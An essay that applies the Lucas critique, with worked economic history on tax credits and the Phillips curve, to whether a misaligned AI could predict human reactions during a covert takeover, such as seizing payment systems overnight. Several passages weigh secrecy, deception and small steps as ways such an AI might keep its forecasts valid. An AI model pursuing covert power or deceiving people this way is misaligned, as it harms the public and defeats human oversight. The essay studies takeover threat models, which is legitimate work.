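# The Lucas critique and an AI's models of how people respond to unprecedented actions

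## The question and the ideas it needs

The Lucas critique comes from a 1976 economics paper, Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Lucas argued that the statistical models governments then used to compare policies could not show what a new policy would do, because the data recorded decisions people had made under the old policy, and they would decide differently under a new one. He wrote about inflation and taxes, but the argument applies to any planner that relies on a learned model of how people respond, including an AI.

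Suppose an AI system has learned from several decades of records how people react to price changes, news and official orders, and it forecasts petrol queues and election turnout better than any ministry. It is now considering taking control of the payment systems of twenty countries in a single night. Its records include many cases of declined cards, failed banks and governments asking the public to stay calm, but none of a morning when every card fails at once and nobody knows who gave the order. The system can still produce a forecast for that morning. How reliable would that forecast be and, if it were poor, could the system find out and correct it in time?

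The answer bears on a dispute over whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people around it, could carry out a long plan against human opposition. Nearly every step of such a plan depends on how people respond, such as whether an official signs a document or an engineer pulls a plug. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that superior reasoning gives a decisive advantage over long horizons, partly because a chess program can return to a position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. The Lucas critique would add a separate reason for doubt, but that reason would be much weaker if the AI could measure new responses quickly and easily.

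### The basic mistake

Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the vault in Kentucky where the US government keeps much of its gold. An analyst who compared each year's spending on guards with that year's robberies would find no relation, because there were no robberies however much the government spent. On that evidence, the government could save money by dismissing the guards without causing any robberies.

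The advice is absurd because the guards are what keep thieves away. The data are accurate, but more of the same kind would not help, since another hundred years without a robbery would only make the analyst more confident. The analyst needs an account of what thieves want and what they expect to meet at the gate.

### A baker's discount

About once a month, a restaurant cancels its order with a bakery, and the baker halves her prices at five o'clock to clear the shelves. She has learned from her till receipts to expect a price cut to sell forty extra loaves. This expectation is a *response model*, which is any model, from a rule of thumb to a neural network, that predicts what people will do after a given action.

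Now she decides to halve the price at five every day. Unlike a one-time discount, which is a single action, this changes her *policy rule*, the regular pattern by which she chooses her actions. For a few days she may well sell the forty extra loaves. Once the discount is no longer a surprise, customers who used to come at noon wait for it, and most of the people who come at five would have paid full price. The bakery has entered a new *regime*, a stretch of time in which the rules and incentives people face, and their beliefs about them, stay roughly the same.

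The baker's figure of forty loaves came from a *reduced-form model*, which describes how behaviour has varied with circumstances without explaining why. A *structural model* derives behaviour from goals, constraints and beliefs. In this case, customers want bread for supper, prefer it fresh, have a limited budget, and expect a discount at five with some probability. To predict what they would do if the discount were certain, the baker can set that probability to one and solve the model again before she changes any prices.

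This works only if something in the model stays the same. The extra pence a customer would pay for a fresh loaf probably do not depend on the baker's discounts. If so, that amount is an *invariant parameter*, which economists also call a deep parameter. Ragnar Frisch had earlier called this property autonomy, as a speaker recalls in the proceedings of the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. If the baker would rather not rely on theory, she can use *re-estimation*, which means starting the daily discount, counting loaves for a fortnight, and refitting her expectation to the new receipts.

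After Lucas, *Economic World Model* (2026) recounts, economists built structural models, which derive decisions from preferences, technology, constraints and expectations. These models become harder to solve as the people in them differ in more ways. A deeper difficulty is knowing which parameters are invariant. In *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Vansteenberghe (2026) distinguishes a coefficient that merely fits a sample, one that is right if a certain model is true, and one that would hold after a change of policy. Evaluating an untried rule requires the third kind, and data from a single regime cannot establish that any coefficient is of that kind. The survey cites a 1976 result by Thomas Sargent in which two reduced-form models fit the same data with identical errors and differ only in which one holds under a new rule. A relation that has held through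 several past changes earns some trust, but its invariance to the next change is still a conjecture.

### The objection in four premises

Applied to the AI planner, the critique comes to this:

1. The AI's response model comes from behaviour under the old rules, incentives and beliefs.
2. The planned act changes those incentives or beliefs.
3. People notice the change and adjust what they do.
4. The plan succeeds only if people respond roughly as the model predicts.

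If all four hold, the forecast is liable to fail exactly where the plan depends on it, and no one could foresee this from the model's good record.

A model's past accuracy doesn't show whether it will predict well under a new regime, because most tests of accuracy are run under the old one. For example, researchers fine-tuned the AI model Centaur on human behaviour, using data from 90% of their participants, and found that it accurately predicted the behaviour of the remaining 10%, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, an article about critics who suspect the model of memorising patterns. This tested the model on new people under the same conditions. The researchers also reported success on scenarios outside the training data, which is closer to what a planner needs, but a new scenario in an experiment still falls short of a change in the rules people live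 under. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the general point that low error on a fixed distribution of cases cannot show how a model will perform once the distribution shifts. Lucas had gone further about the economic models of his day, arguing that the features that made them successful at short-term forecasting had no bearing on their value for choosing policies.

Premise 3, that people notice, leaves the most room for argument. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that if a central bank's surprises depart systematically from their usual pattern, forward-looking people revise their beliefs about future policy and change their behaviour, so responses estimated from past data no longer apply. The paper also cites Leeper and Zha's 2003 argument that a small enough departure, called a *modest intervention*, avoids this problem because the public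 would take a long time to learn that anything had changed. The baker who cuts prices twice in one month, instead of her usual once, can still rely on her figure of forty loaves. Vansteenberghe reports that economists who have tested for the critique in monetary data disagree about how much it matters in practice.

A planner might therefore hope to move in small steps or in secret, but while secrecy may postpone people's adjustment, it also makes that adjustment harder to foresee. Lucas argued that when a policy changes through decisions that follow no announced pattern, people learn of the change only gradually and adjust unsystematically, in ways an econometrician cannot predict. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence".

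As for premise 4, it depends on the plan. A plan that would work whatever people did is out of the objection's reach.

### The reply in three

The usual reply grants that the first forecast may be bad and denies that this matters much:

5. People's responses to the act are observable.
6. Observation is fast compared with the pace of the plan.
7. The planner can correct its errors before any of them is fatal.

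On this view, the AI needs a model good enough for the next step, not a correct model of the whole plan, because it can re-estimate the model as it goes. A reader commenting on Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* illustrated this with pinball, where an expert tries to keep the machine in states that the next action can still control and away from the chaotic ones.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows formally that there are efficient ways to find predictors that are calibrated even though they influence the social outcomes they predict. Calibration means roughly that events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. But the paper also shows that a predictor can be calibrated in this way while its loss, measured on the outcomes it brings about, is as high as it could be, so a planner needs more than calibration.

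Lucas knew the reply, because the forecasters he criticised already re-estimated their equations. When an equation had predicted too high for several periods running, they lowered its constant term by the average miss, and he credited this habit with making their forecasts better than the published model's. He thought it sensible for forecasting but inadequate for choosing policies, first because some policies change behaviour at once. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people largely keep up their spending out of a smaller take-home income, so the share they spend rises immediately and the next forecast is already wrong. Where behaviour shifts slowly, planners seldom count the later damage. Equations linking inflation to unemployment had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of those years, but had missed the unfavourable shift that the inflation led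 to.

Fort Knox illustrates the demand in premise 7. The analyst could propose dismissing the guards and re-estimating. A robbery would be easy to observe and quickly reported, but the gold would be gone by the time the analyst had that first new data point. A *one-shot action* is an action like this one, which nobody can rehearse at full scale or take back.

Small trials beforehand help with some actions, but they miss *equilibrium effects*, which appear only when an action reaches many people at once and they react to one another. For example, a trial that gives ten customers a private voucher would not show the queue that could form at five o'clock if everyone were offered one.

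### Two other objections

Human behaviour is noisy and may be chaotic. Heninger and Johnson compare it to the weather, where small measurement errors grow exponentially and simulations predict worse than historical averages after about ten days. They suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable in the same way, which would make people harder to manipulate, even for a superintelligence.

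The Lucas critique is a different objection from the one based on chaos. Independent noise in individuals tends to cancel out in a crowd, and Heninger and Johnson themselves accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable. But a change of incentives can push a whole population the same way, so its effects do not cancel out. The critique also applies to people who are calm and consistent. In one of Lucas's examples, the consumer behaves optimally throughout, and Lucas calls the resulting forecast "correctibly incorrect", meaning that an observer who understood the consumer's aims could have got it right. That kind of understanding would not extend a weather forecast to next month, because the limit there comes from chaos.

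According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, distinguished natural events from social ones in 1928 because an economic forecast published with authority alters the activity it describes. A weather forecast, by contrast, does not change a storm's course. Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting by theory and statistics alone was impossible, but three later scholars answered that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it causes. Computer scientists now use the term *performative prediction* for cases where deploying a predictive model changes the behaviour it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a loop in which someone optimises the model and deploys it, and the data then shift.

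Barak and Edelman doubt long plans mostly because predictions, like weather forecasts, become less reliable further into the future, so their doubts apply less to shorter plans. But if people's behaviour jumps on the first day, limiting the plan to a week doesn't make that jump easier to forecast.

The other related idea is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates it with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and perhaps births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and still have children.

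Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. In the extremal variant, selection leads into conditions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks that relation, and in the adversarial variant, other agents with different goals break it.

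Most of these failures can occur in a system with no people in it. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a builder who puts up so many windmills that they change the wind. The Lucas critique applies only where people form a view of their situation, and it doesn't require a proxy. The AI that seizes the payment systems may be pursuing exactly the quantity it cares about and still misjudge how the public will respond. The two ideas overlap where people respond to being measured, and Manheim and Garrabrant call them closely related. Steele considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic because it is only a warning, whereas the Lucas critique leaves a way to forecast, which is to include people's likely reactions in the analysis.

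### Where the evidence comes from

Ten cases, the last hypothetical, bear on the seven premises. The important details in each are what data the model came from, what was new, how far the forecast missed, how quickly anyone corrected it, and what the correction required.

| Case | Premises at stake |
|---|---|
| Lucas's tax credit | 1 and 2: how far estimates from one policy rule mislead about another |
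| American monetary policy since the 1960s | 3 and 6: whether people notice a new rule, and how long re-estimation takes |
| Demand for a railway before it opened | 1: whether a structural model can carry old data into a new situation |
| The lockdowns of 2020 | 3 and 6: how people adjust in an emergency, and how soon the data show it |
| Scoring algorithms | 3 and 7: whether refitting keeps up with people who learn the score |
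| Economic rules designed by AI | 1: whether rules worked out on a model of people suit actual people |
| Language models as stand-ins for people | 1: whether a very broad record makes up for a missing precedent |
| Rapid trials on users and voters | 5 and 6: what quick experiments can reveal, and what they miss |
| An AI set to supervise the financial system | 2, 6 and 7: whether correction can outrun a crisis |
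| A covert bid for power by an AI | All seven, with 4 and 7 carrying the most weight |

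## Lucas's argument worked through on a tax credit

The models that governments used in the early 1970s ran to many equations, but Lucas reduced them to one line:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

The list y(t) describes the state of the economy in period t, with quantities such as output, prices and the stock of machines. The list x(t) contains outside influences, including government policies such as tax rates, and e(t) contains random shocks. F is the general form of the equations, which the economist chooses in advance. θ (theta) is a list of fixed numbers that describe how strongly people respond, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. The economist estimates θ from past records. To compare two policies, she puts the future path of x under each policy into the equation and calculates the resulting path of y.

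The comparison means something only if θ stays put while x changes. But the numbers in θ summarise decisions, and a firm cannot decide whether to buy a machine that will last for years without some view of future taxes. To hold θ fixed under every policy is to assume that people's views of the future stay the same even when the future they are trying to foresee has changed. Lucas therefore gave policy an equation of its own:

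x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

G is the policy rule, which gives the government's action in each state of the economy. λ (lambda) stands for the parameters of that rule, and η (eta) for the unsystematic part of policy. A change of policy is now a change in λ, which changes both x and how people respond to x. In the bakery, x is today's price, λ is how often the baker cuts it, and θ is the forty extra loaves. Her receipts show θ only for monthly discounts, which are one value of λ. She needs the whole function θ(λ), which more years of monthly discounts would not reveal.

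Lucas claimed little originality for this. Ragnar Frisch had complained in 1938 that the equations in Jan Tinbergen's pioneering models were not autonomous, and *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo, 1944) discussed the same problem. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) also quotes Jacob Marschak, who wrote in 1953 that a government must take account of changes in structure, including those its own decisions cause. Marschak thought such changes were rare, and expected economists to work out the new structure from new data and their knowledge of past changes. The reply now made to Lucas, that a planner can simply re-estimate, is therefore more than twenty years older than his paper. Lucas traced his own view of forecasting to Frank Knight and to John Muth, who in 1961 gave the name "rational expectations" to the assumption that people's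 forecasts match the true probabilities.

### What a firm gains from a credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. The United States introduced one in 1962, at 7%. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much investment such measures produced, and Lucas chose their work as his example because he thought it was the best of its kind. Their method treated every tax change as permanent. Lucas pointed out that a credit meant to fight recessions is useful because it is temporary, as firms then have a reason to buy equipment now that they would otherwise have bought later.

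His model starts from a firm deciding whether to buy one more machine. The firm buys until the cost of the machine today equals what it expects to get back next year, discounted at the interest rate r. It gets back the machine's earnings after tax, plus the value of the part that has not worn out. The firm's estimate of that value depends on whether it expects a tax credit next year. If a credit is available then, anyone can buy new machines at a discount, so a used machine is worth less.

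Suppose a machine costs $100, r is 0.14, and machines depreciate by 15% a year. Lucas took both rates from Hall and Jorgenson; the $100 price is illustrative. We can leave out the profits tax because a constant rate does not change the ratios below. If there is no credit now and the firm expects none, it needs $114 next year to break even. It will have $85 worth of machine left, so the machine must earn $29.

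Now the government grants a 7% credit and everyone believes it is permanent. The machine costs $93, and the firm needs $106.02 back next year. The remaining 85% of the machine will be worth only $79.05, because rival buyers also get the credit. The machine must earn the other $26.97, which is only $2.03 less than it had to earn without the $7 credit.

If everyone knows instead that the credit will end next year, the firm still pays $93 and still needs $106.02 back, but the used machine will be worth the full $85, so the machine has to earn only $21.02. The same $7 credit now lowers the amount the machine must earn by $7.98, nearly four times as much as when the credit is expected to stay.

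Lucas let the credit follow a simple random rule. In any year without a credit, there is a probability q that one will be available next year. In any year with a credit, there is a probability p that it will continue. Firms know both numbers. The difference between the hurdle in a year without the credit and in a year with it is then the size of the credit multiplied by

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where δ (delta) is the rate of depreciation. Since he assumed that demand for the industry's product falls along a straight line as its price rises, the extra capital that firms want is proportional to this difference. The ratio between two values of the expression is therefore also the ratio between two investment responses.

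When q is near 0 and p near 1, firms rarely expect a credit but expect to keep it once it comes. The expression then reduces to r + δ, or 0.29. Hall and Jorgenson had implicitly assumed this case. When q is near 1 and p near 0, the credit comes and goes every year, and the expression becomes 2 + r − δ, or 1.99, about seven times the first response. For a more realistic case, Lucas supposed that the credit stays off for five years on average and then on for one, so that q is 0.2 and p is 0. This gives 1.31, about 4.5 times the response to a permanent credit.

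| What firms expect | q | p | Fall in the hurdle on a $100 machine | Multiple of the permanent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, then permanent | 0 | 1 | $2.03 | 1 |
| A single year, never expected and never repeated | 0 | 0 | $7.98 | 3.9 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.2 | 0 | $9.17 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | 1 | 0 | $13.93 | 6.9 |

Lucas did not work out the single-year case, but it comes from the same formula. The effect is larger in the realistic case because firms also change what they do while the credit is off. If there is a one-in-five chance of a credit next year, a machine bought today may lose value, so its hurdle rises from $29 to $30.19. Some firms therefore delay purchases until the credit arrives.

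Lucas offered these figures as orders of magnitude. He assumed that firms reach their desired stock of machines within a year, and thought that modeling delays better would probably lower the figure of 4.5 somewhat. His formula compares years with and without the credit after firms are used to the on-off rule, so it does not measure the effect of introducing the rule. It also assumes that firms know p and q. For the actual credit of 1962, he wrote, an economist would have to infer what rule firms thought the government was following, which was difficult and perhaps impossible because the policy was so new. This last caveat matters more than the ratios to a planner considering an unprecedented act, because a structural model can be solved again under any rule, but only after someone specifies which rule people will believe is in effect.

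### Which way the error runs

The old method underestimated the response by a factor of four, but this error would not have harmed a government that only wanted as much investment as possible. The Lucas critique implies that the response will differ from the forecast, but predicting the direction requires a theory of the particular case. An underestimate like this could help an AI whose plan needs at least a certain number of people to comply, but it could cause a plan that needs a moderate response to fail.

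A government trying to steady the economy is in the second position. If investment in one year is four times what was expected, the economy can overheat, and some of the purchases would otherwise have been made in earlier years. Auerbach and Summers (1979), in *The Investment Tax Credit*, add that firms expecting a credit will delay buying in a mild recession and so deepen it. In their example, a firm expects a 10% credit next year and would otherwise be indifferent between buying a $100 machine now and buying it then. If the machine normally returns 10%, waiting doubles the first-year profit on it.

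American firms had reason to think about timing. Congress suspended the credit in October 1966, supposedly until the end of 1967, but restored it in March 1967. It repealed the credit in 1969, supposedly for good, and brought it back in 1971. In 1975 it raised the credit to 10%, officially as a temporary measure, but in 1976 it extended the increase through 1980. Over the first decade, periods with the credit lasted a little over three years on average and periods without it a little over one, which puts p near 0.7 and q near 0.8. Lucas's formula then gives a response slightly more than four times the permanent case, close to his own estimate even though the pattern is quite different. But nobody could have calculated those averages in 1966, because the credit had never been withdrawn before.

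Auerbach and Summers simulated this history on a commercial model with several hundred equations and found that the changes in the credit had made investment lower and more volatile than a constant credit would have. They acknowledged that the simulations assumed firms took each current tax law to be permanent. Lucas's objection therefore applies to their results, and their separate argument about firms that wait to invest suggests that the actual swings in investment were larger.

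Direct evidence that the estimates moved is more limited. In *Investment, Taxation and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Dufour refitted a version of the Hall and Jorgenson model step by step through American data from 1956 to 1972 and cautiously concluded that such shifts may be observable around the tax credits.

A cleaner case came thirty years later, when a 2002 law let American firms immediately deduct 30% of the cost of certain equipment from taxable income. A 2003 law raised this to 50%. Both provisions were due to expire at the end of 2004. In *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, House and Shapiro (2008) used ordinary statistical equations fitted to data from 1965 to 2000 to forecast what investment in each type of capital would have been without the laws, then compared the forecasts with what firms bought. Investment rose sharply in the types that stood to gain most. They estimated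 that the quantity of capital goods supplied rises by 6% to 14% for each 1% rise in the price firms are in effect willing to pay.

The study used a reduced-form model to estimate the path investment would have taken if nothing had changed, and a structural model, in which firms know that the offer will expire, to predict the pattern of responses to look for. The structural model implies that the incentive to buy early is strongest for the goods that last longest. Lucas's formula has the same property. Lowering depreciation from 15% to 2% a year raises his ratio from 4.5 to more than 8.

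The timing fit the model less well. Investment in the favoured types rose in the last months of 2001, before the president had signed the first law, and did not clearly fall when the tax break expired. House and Shapiro attribute the early rise to anticipation, since the House of Representatives had passed a bill in October 2001 and the final law covered purchases back to 11 September. Legislators routinely backdate such laws because they have learned from experience that firms would otherwise stop buying while the bill was under debate. House and Shapiro estimated the size of the response from the same purchases they were explaining, so their result supports the model's account of who would respond most but does not show that anyone could have forecast the total.

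### What re-estimation can repair

In Lucas's tax example, re-estimating the equation would eventually work. If the government kept to its on-off rule, an economist who refitted the old equation after each credit would find that firms respond about 4.5 times as strongly as she had thought, and her next forecast would be much better. But with five years off and one on, she would get a new observation only every six years on average, and her new estimate would hold only until the government changed the rule again.

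Some errors shrink even if nobody corrects them. In another of Lucas's examples, a consumer spends a fixed share of his long-run income, which he estimates by averaging his income over past years, giving recent years the most weight. An economist has fitted an equation with those weights. The government then announces a permanent supplement to his income. He understands the announcement and immediately raises his spending by the same share of the supplement, but the equation's prediction rises only gradually as the supplement enters the average. With plausible numbers (a discount factor of 0.95 and weights that fall by 30% a year), the equation predicts a third of the true increase in the first year, just over half in the second and nearly nine tenths in the sixth. The forecast is worst at the start, when a planner whose next move depends on the first response most needs it. For some other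 policies the error never fades. If the supplement grows steadily, for example, the equation's predictions can stay too high or too low forever.

The practical forecasters of the time did better than a fixed equation, and Lucas wanted to explain how they could predict the next quarter so well with models he considered useless for choosing policies. They worked as if θ changed over time. Lucas noticed that they hardly used data from before 1947, although figures for 1929 to 1946 were available and, according to the official theory, observations from extreme years should be especially informative. They also refitted their equations often, and the estimates did not settle down as the data accumulated.

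Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had just proposed a method that made this explicit. In their adaptive regression, θ follows a random walk, which means that each period's value equals the last one plus a random shock:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + shock

Under this assumption, a good forecaster gives recent observations most of the weight and uses the latest errors to adjust the estimates. Cooley and Prescott showed that this method predicted well over short horizons, but over long ones the shocks accumulate. If θ typically moves by 1% a quarter, a forecast of it will be off by about 1% next quarter, 2% after a year and 10% after twenty-five years, and the error has no upper limit. This is what Lucas meant when he wrote that small errors in short-term forecasts are consistent with infinite variance in the long-run behaviour of the system.

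He also suspected that much of the drift was systematic, caused partly by technology and partly by people adapting to changes in whatever they were trying to forecast. Adaptive methods can follow slow drift, but not a sudden jump like the one a temporary surcharge causes.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, simulated the cycle of acting and refitting for an investment tax credit. In their model, the government at first left the credit unchanged. Economists estimated how firms invested, and the government computed the best credit policy, assuming this behaviour would not change. Firms then adjusted to the new policy, the economists announced a structural change and estimated the equation again, and the government computed another policy. The cycle repeated until it settled down or clearly would not.

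The cycle usually settled on a policy, but simple alternatives could do better, typically by a wide margin. In one run, performance improved in the first two rounds and deteriorated after the third. The final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit unchanged, by roughly the equivalent of missing every target by an extra 10%. In another run, the cycle never settled. Each new policy caused a larger change in investment than the last, and the swings in the economy grew.

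This result is a problem for the reply that errors can be corrected along the way. The economists in the simulation could observe firms' responses quickly and easily, and they identified the new behaviour correctly every time. They still went wrong because each correction was also a new policy, and firms responded to that too. Premises 5 and 6, that responses are observable and observation is fast, can therefore both hold while premise 7 fails.

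It is less clear how much this should worry a capable planner. The simulated government never learned that its own changes were moving the estimates, and a planner that noticed the pattern after two rounds could add it to its model. Kydland and Prescott argued that this would not be enough, because firms act today on what they expect the government to do later, and a government that always picks the best action for the moment cannot credibly promise to do otherwise. In their example, people build houses on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, whatever it says now. A planner that understood this perfectly could still face this problem unless it could bind itself to a policy in advance. The argument is weaker where nobody knows the planner exists, since people then cannot anticipate its choices.

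### Policies that people do not know about

The tax calculation worked because the economist and the firms had the same p and q in mind, and an actor that hides gives up that shared view. Lucas remarked that the assumption was consistent with the American constitution, citing the section on how bills become law. He claimed that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both sides share a view of the events that people are trying to forecast. He did not assume that people are uncannily good at working out what a government is doing. If a policy changes without announcement, people may at first notice little more than extra noise.

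Lucas accepted a colleague's point that a government can fool people some of the time, but denied that this helped the forecaster. When a government has deliberately misled consumers, it is unclear what they believe about their future income, so the forecaster can't use the structural model. There is no reason to expect the old equation to be accurate either.

According to Johnson (2024), in *Expecting Robert Lucas*, the conventional wisdom among central bankers was that markets should be left guessing about future interest rates, because different guesses would keep buyers and sellers trading. Johnson explains Lucas's objection to this through Knight's distinction between risk, to which people can attach probabilities, and uncertainty, to which they cannot. People who cannot make sense of a policy cannot work out their best plan, so an economist who predicts behaviour by working out people's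 best plans cannot predict what they will do.

Auerbach and Summers warned that announcing future changes in the tax credit would make firms more certain of them and so worsen the bunching of purchases. Telling citizens about policy in advance, as Lucas advised, makes their response easier to predict, but the government may still not want that response. Lucas allowed that an economy might do better with some person or group deciding policy than under fixed rules. But he argued that nobody could establish this from data, because data can support comparisons only between rules.

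If an AI acts in secret, its response model may still predict people's behavior well while the secret holds. Bank clerks who do not know that anything has changed will treat a forged instruction much as they treated genuine ones, because they believe the old rule still applies. The model becomes less reliable once the effects are visible. If every card fails one morning, some people will suspect a foreign attack, others a software fault or a collapse of the banks, and what they do will depend on which they believe. The AI knows its own policy rule exactly, but the public responds to the rule it imagines, so solving a structural model under the true rule would give the AI the wrong answer.

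An actor that lies about its plans may be able to forecast people's responses better than one that stays silent, and on this point Lucas seems too pessimistic. Suppose a government announces a permanent credit but privately intends to withdraw it after a year. If firms believe the announcement, they will respond as they would to a permanent credit, and the government can forecast that response with the old method because it knows how long firms expect the credit to last. This depends on nearly everyone believing the announcement, and it works less well the second time. After a supposedly permanent repeal lasted only two years, American firms had good reason to judge for themselves how likely Congress was to keep to its next announcement.

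Lucas went further and wrote that forecasting the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions appeared to be beyond "conceivable future models as well". He argued for this but did not prove it, and he was thinking of forecasters who saw quarterly statistics. An AI that could read millions of messages an hour would learn what people believed far sooner than any ministry could in 1976. But it could not learn those beliefs in advance, because nobody forms a view about who made the cards fail until they fail.

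## American monetary policy since the 1960s

According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Lucas's critique began when the organiser of a 1973 conference asked him to survey the evidence on the Phillips curve, a relation between unemployment and inflation that governments used when deciding how much of each to accept. Since the 1960s, inflation had exceeded forecasts made with the curve, and American economists kept refitting it. They were doing roughly what people usually recommend in reply to Lucas, which is to measure the new responses and correct the model.

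### A curve that looked like a menu

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared British wage growth with unemployment over almost a century. He fitted a curve to the years from 1861 to 1913:

wage growth = −0.90 + 9.64 × U^(−1.39)

Here U is the unemployment rate, and both quantities are percentages. At 2.5% unemployment the formula gives wage growth of 1.8% a year, and at 5% it gives almost none. Since wages can rise as fast as productivity without pushing up prices, Phillips concluded that unemployment of roughly 2.5% would keep prices stable. Gordon (2008) notes in *The History of the Phillips Curve* that later wage growth stayed remarkably close to this pre-1914 curve, except in 1951 and 1952, after a jump in import prices.

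Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the Phillips curve in 1960 and looked for an American version. They found that it did not fit the 1930s or the two world wars, and that it had already moved once. Prices had been stable at about 3% unemployment in the other pre-war years, but stable prices seemed to require 5% to 6% in the 1950s. They warned that the curve could move again. Even so, advisers to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson treated it as a set of options from which the country could choose less unemployment by accepting slightly more inflation.

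The government cut taxes in 1964 and 1965 and then spent heavily on the Vietnam War. Unemployment, which had been 5.5% in late 1963, stayed below 4% from 1966 to 1970. Inflation rose from under 2% in 1963 to 5.5% in 1970, and year after year it exceeded the forecasts of the large econometric models.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had separately explained why this would happen. Suppose everyone expects 1% inflation and sets wages accordingly. If the government stimulates demand, firms hire more people and inflation rises to 3%. Once people notice, they build 3% into the next wage agreements, and keeping unemployment that low then requires inflation above 3%. Inflation holds steady only at the unemployment rate at which people's expectations prove correct, which Friedman called the natural rate. On this account, the curve of the 1950s depended on people expecting little inflation, and a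 government that exploited it would teach them to expect more.

### How quickly the estimates caught up

Economists tested this idea with an equation of the following kind:

inflation = a × expected inflation + b × unemployment + other influences

The number b is negative, and economists disagreed about the size of a. If a is less than one, each round of wage and price rises is smaller than the last, and an extra point of inflation eventually grows to 1/(1 − a) points and stops. Policymakers can then still keep unemployment lower by accepting higher inflation, but the same reduction in unemployment adds more inflation in the long run than it does at first. If a equals one, the rounds never shrink, and inflation keeps rising for as long as unemployment stays below the natural rate.

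Solow estimated *a* at about 0.4 in 1969. His former student Robert Gordon estimated it repeatedly over the next eight years. Goutsmedt and Rubin traced Gordon's published figures in *Robert J. Gordon and the introduction of the natural rate hypothesis* (2018). The last column below is calculated from the formula.

| Published | Gordon's estimate of a | What one extra point of inflation grows to |
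|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.45 | 1.8 points |
| 1971 | 0.6 | 2.5 points |
| 1972 | 0.4 on early data, almost 0.8 on the latest | 1.7 points, then almost 5 |
| 1977 | about 1 | no limit |

The early figures led to confident advice. In 1970 Gordon calculated that unemployment of 3.8% would bring steady inflation of 5.3%. The next year he urged the government to reach its unemployment target as fast as possible and stay there. Solow, discussing the 1970 paper, said that Friedman's idea got "essentially no support from the data". But by the end of that year the equation had predicted a marked fall in inflation that did not happen.

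In 1971 Gordon's statistical tests rejected a value of one at the 1% level, but he accepted that value later in the decade. The tests may still have been sound. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but assumes that the number being estimated stays constant.

In his 1972 paper, Gordon let the coefficient *a* rise with expected inflation until it reached one at about 7%. He reasoned that people overlook low inflation but write cost-of-living clauses into their contracts when it is high. In Lucas's terms, he was trying to estimate how the response depends on the regime, instead of refitting a single number. The new model fitted no better than the old one, and Gordon later dropped it without saying why. From 1975 he assumed that *a* was one. Goutsmedt and Rubin point out that this was two years before his own estimates supported the assumption, and they credit Friedman's influence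 along with the rising figures. In his own history, Gordon says that *a* reached one in 1972.

Even if the earlier date is right, learning was slow. Inflation had begun to climb in 1963, and Friedman had published his argument in 1968. By the time Gordon's estimate reached one, consumer-price inflation had risen to 12% in late 1974 and unemployment to 9% in 1975.

In 1971, Thomas Sargent showed that economists were misinterpreting the coefficient on past inflation. They could not observe people's expectations, so they used an average of past inflation instead. If people expect a fraction v of past inflation to continue, and a fraction a of expected inflation passes into actual inflation, then the measured coefficient is a × v, and economists cannot separate the two without further information. When inflation comes and goes, a sensible person expects only part of last year's inflation to persist.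 A measured coefficient of 0.45 could therefore mean that a was one all along and v was 0.45, with v rising as inflation became more persistent. Gordon later found coefficients of 0.40 for 1892–1929, 0.60 for 1929–53 and 1.06 for 1954–80, which fits this interpretation.

Measuring people's expectations directly could have distinguished the two numbers, but only for the policy then in force. Solow preferred surveys for this purpose, although he thought they counted against Friedman's explanation.

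### What officials believed

Romer and Romer (2002), in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, attribute the large changes in American policy over fifty years mainly to changes in what policymakers believed about the economy. Primiceri (2005), in *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, built a model around a similar idea. Officials in the model re-estimate the Phillips curve every quarter, then choose the policy that would be best if their latest estimates were correct. Each new quarter of data gets a weight of about 1.5%, so roughly the last eleven and a half years get half the total weight. Primiceri chose this learning speed rather than estimating it, though other learning schemes gave similar results.

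In the early 1960s, American monetary policymakers put the natural rate of unemployment between 4% and 5%, which was too low. They also estimated that only about half of any rise in inflation would persist, so they saw little reason to react when it rose. They later learned that inflation was persistent, but then misjudged how unemployment affected it. When they pushed unemployment above what they believed was the natural rate, inflation barely fell, because the true natural rate was higher. They concluded that unemployment had little effect on inflation, and that bringing inflation down would require ruinously high unemployment.

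Real officials expressed views much like those of the policymakers in Primiceri's model. In a 1978 survey of estimates, the economist Arthur Okun found that economists, on average, expected a one-point cut in inflation to reduce output by 10% of a year's total. The president's economic report for 1979 dismissed a deliberate recession as ineffective. In Primiceri's model, policymakers turned against inflation only when new data made the trade-off with unemployment look less bad. Inflation rose far less in a simulation where they knew the Phillips curve's coefficients and were wrong only about the natural rate of unemployment.

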